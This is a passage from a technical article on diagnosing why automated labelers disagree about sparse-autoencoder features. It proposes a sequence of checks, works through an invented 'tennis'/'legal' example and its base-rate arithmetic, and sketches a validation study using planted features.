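Adding a different type of labeler may help more than a better formula. Mixtures of leading commercial and open models gave the most independent information of the combinations tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the language models.

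### A sequence of checks

Disagreements about feature labels are easier to test than disagreements about sentence labels, because researchers can measure a feature's activations on new inputs instead of relying on votes. The following sequence combines methods from separate studies. Nobody has validated it as a whole, so its results can provide evidence for a cause but can't establish it.

1. Run each labeler several times with new draws of examples, and compare the distance between labelers with the distance between runs of one labeler.
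2. Give all the labelers the same examples and see how much of the difference remains.
3. Sort held-out activating examples into clusters. Score each label on each cluster, then score the union of the labels ("fits A or B").
4. Test whether the feature has a recognizable pattern without using any label, for instance with Paulo and Belrose's intruder test.
5. Look for the feature in SAEs trained with other seeds, and measure its effect on the model's output.

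Repeated runs come first because noise affects every later result. With a new draw alone, van der Ben and colleagues found that the lists of top-scoring features could overlap no more than chance would produce. For the labels themselves, the distance left after allowing for noise is

D = B − (W₁ + W₂) / 2

where B is the average cosine distance between labels from different labelers, and W₁ and W₂ are the average distances between two runs of each labeler. For independent runs and embeddings of length 1, D is half the squared distance between the two labelers' average embeddings. It is zero if those averages are the same, although an estimate from a few runs can fall slightly below zero.

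Suppose, as a plausible example, that B is 0.45 and both within-labeler distances are 0.40. D is then 0.05, only 11% of the distance between the labelers. Since little of the disagreement is between the methods, it is more useful to find out why each labeler is so unstable. If a labeler's labels become more consistent with 40 examples per run instead of 10, the instability probably came from which examples were chosen by chance. If the labels vary even when the examples stay the same, the language model's randomness is contributing.

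The table gives the result that each cause should produce if it acts alone.

| Check | Noise | Labeler bias | Several meanings | Poorly defined feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Runs of one labeler differ about as much as the two labelers do | Each labeler is consistent, and the gap between them remains | One labeler may switch among the same few meanings | Labels vary without returning to the same meanings |
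| Same examples | The gap shrinks if different draws caused it | The gap closes if the bias is in choosing examples, and stays if it is in describing them | Labels may converge on one meaning or combine several | Labels may agree on an accidental pattern |
| Scores by cluster | The labels score about equally | One label is worse on most clusters, or fits too many other texts | Each label fits a different cluster, and the union does better than either | All labels and their union score poorly |
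| Intruder test | Well above 20% | Well above 20% | Higher within clusters than across them | Near 20% if there is no pattern, higher if the pattern is only hard to describe |
| Seeds and output effects | Not informative | Not informative | Effects may differ between clusters, or other SAEs may split the feature | The feature may be missing elsewhere, or have a clear effect that input labels miss |

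Identifying bias also requires checking whether the same kind of error recurs when the labelers name other features. Several causes can apply at once. For example, a feature may have two meanings while one labeler consistently describes only the stronger one. It is therefore better to estimate how much each cause contributes than to choose a single cause.

### Controls for the cluster scores

The cluster scores need controls because the union of two labels always fits at least as many activating examples as either label alone. The scores must also count false matches. The union should score better than one of the labels combined with a label from an unrelated feature.

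A clustering algorithm can also divide examples that have only one meaning. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compares the quality of a neuron's clusters with a "null", the quality expected if there were no real clusters. For the geometry of the clusters, it estimates this null from rotated copies of the same embeddings, but rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot remove real clusters. A better comparison would use artificial points with the same overall spread but no separate groups. Gupta and Kumar also pasted image patches that matched a cluster into other images. These patches raised the neuron's activation more than unrelated patches did, which is more direct evidence that the neuron responds to what the cluster shows.

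The scorer also needs a control. In the fuzzing tests that Chen examined, a rule that only counted markers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. When Chen gave activating and non-activating texts the same pattern of markers, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.499. Scores for each cluster should therefore be higher than both those from a rule that ignores the label and those from the same scorer with a shuffled label.

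### One feature from start to finish

In this invented example, labeler P names a feature "tennis matches", and labeler Q names it "legal proceedings". P uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Q uses a sample from the whole activation range, along with similar texts that do not activate the feature. Both read each text only up to its most strongly activating token.

Over five runs of each labeler, the average distance between the labelers is 0.55 and the average distance between runs of one labeler is 0.15, so D is 0.40. When both labelers receive the same activating examples, the distance between them falls to 0.40 and D to 0.25. Choosing different examples therefore accounts for 0.15 of the original distance, and noise for another 0.15. The remaining 0.25 comes from how the labelers process the examples. Most of Q's contrastive texts concern sport, which leads it to give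 tennis less weight.

The held-out sample has 200 texts that activate the feature and 200 similar texts that do not. The activating texts form two clusters, one of 120 texts about tennis and one of 80 about law.

| Label | Tennis cluster | Legal cluster | False matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tennis matches" | 108 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 12 | 0.69 |
| "Legal proceedings" | 6 of 120 | 68 of 80 | 26 | 0.49 |
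| Either label | 110 of 120 | 70 of 80 | 36 | 0.87 |
| "Tennis matches" or a borrowed label | 108 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 32 | 0.65 |

The union of the two labels scores much better than either label alone, while adding an unrelated label worsens the score. This is expected for a feature with several meanings.

The intruder test gives a similar result. Accuracy is 90% when the four activating examples come from one cluster and 68% when they come from both. A mixture should cause a drop of about this size. With a 60/40 mix, half of all sets of four contain exactly one example of one of the meanings. That example looks as much like an intruder as the real intruder does, so even a perfect observer would be right only about 75% of the time.

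The feature also appears in 8 of 10 SAEs trained with other seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A researcher might now reasonably call it polysemantic.

In the output test, setting the feature to zero makes the model less likely to write "court" after texts from either cluster, and has little effect on other words about tennis or law. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation affects behavior associated with both concepts. By that standard, this feature has one function. The researcher then writes 50 texts that lead up to "basketball court", "food court" or "royal court", and 43 activate the feature. The label "the next word is likely to be 'court'" covers both clusters and the new texts.

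P and Q differed partly because of noise and partly because of their designs, but both were limited by not seeing the next word. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* proposes, but does not try, a simple test that could have revealed this limitation earlier. The test compares the words just before the activation peak across examples, then does the same for the words just after it. If the words after the peak are much more alike than those before it, the feature probably concerns the output.

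### Why most disagreements may still be false alarms

A researcher who screens thousands of features needs to know how often disagreement correctly identifies a polysemantic one. Suppose that 20% of features are polysemantic, and that labelers disagree on 70% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 features, the counts are:

| | Labelers disagree | Labelers agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | 140 | 60 | 200 |
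| Other | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Only 140 of the 380 disagreements, about 37%, occur on polysemantic features. The methods also agree on 60 of the 200 polysemantic features, so neither agreement nor disagreement is conclusive.

The checks can improve these odds. Suppose that ignoring differences no larger than those between repeated runs lowers the disagreement rate to 60% for polysemantic features and 10% for the rest. There would then be 120 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 60% of the alarms would be correct. However, another 20 polysemantic features would be missed.

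Alternatively, suppose the cluster scores flag 80% of polysemantic features and 10% of the others as having several meanings, whether or not the labelers disagree. Among the original 380 disagreements, that would leave 112 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so 82% of the alarms would be correct. The figure would be lower if both tests made mistakes on the same features, for example because they used the same misleading examples. The result depends on these rates, none of which comes from a study, so researchers need to measure them before using disagreement as an automatic filter.

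### Labelers that test their own proposals

Some labelers already include parts of this sequence. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, introduced one for image models in March 2026:

1. It keeps a neuron only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times its median, which removes neurons without a strong preference.
2. It crops the 20 strongest images to the activating region and sorts the crops into clusters.
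3. For each cluster, it uses CLIP to choose the two best-matching concepts from a word list.
4. It generates new images of each concept and measures the activation rate, the share of them that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do. It discards concepts with low rates.

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the images that activated it most strongly suggested two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", with activation rates of 0.26 and 0.98 respectively. If two ordinary labelers had each returned one of these concepts, comparing these rates would have shown that they disagreed because one label was a bad guess, not because the neuron had a second meaning.

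On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for Ji and colleagues' method and 58% for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list. Part of the gap exists because Ji and colleagues discard concepts below the initial average and then recalculate the average from the rest. Without the verification step, the average was 73%, and that version still benefited from removing neurons at the start. The method also depends on the image generator. For a model trained on satellite images, which the generated pictures did not resemble, the average fell to 75%.

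Like other tests that use inputs generated from a label, this one may accept a concept that is too narrow. The method chooses the number of clusters using a score that is undefined for a single cluster, so the score alone cannot show that a neuron has only one meaning. The method also does not measure how much the labels change between runs.

### Testing the sequence on planted features

To test whether the whole sequence works, researchers would need features whose labels disagree for a known reason. *FIND* (2023) offers a model. This benchmark tests whether an automatic interpreter can describe artificial functions with known descriptions, including numerical functions, text operations and small modules built on language models. Its tools can also combine or corrupt the functions.

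A validation experiment could plant the following kinds of feature:

- features that respond to one concept, either broad or narrow
- features that respond to two unrelated concepts, in proportions such as 50/50, 80/20 and 95/5
- features with random activations, matched to real features in how often and how strongly they activate
- features that depend on the next word

Researchers could mix two real SAE features that have well-tested labels by taking the larger of their activations on each token. This mixture would be more realistic than one made with an artificial function. They could also introduce labeler bias by showing one labeler only the strongest examples or telling it to use broad terms, and add noise by drawing fewer examples. Some test cases should combine causes, such as a feature with two meanings and a biased labeler.

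The researchers running the checks should not know which cause applies to each feature. They would set their thresholds on half of the features and test them on the rest, then report how often the sequence of checks confused each cause with every other. With 200 test features per cause, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The sequence should also beat simpler methods, such as using the raw distance between two labels or the cluster scores alone, because it takes far more resources to run.

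Success on planted features would not guarantee success on real ones, which may have vaguer boundaries and weaker patterns. Researchers also could not estimate the base rates from this experiment, because they would choose how many features of each kind to plant. To estimate those rates, people would need to examine a random sample of real features, including ones on which the labelers agree, using examples from the whole activation range.
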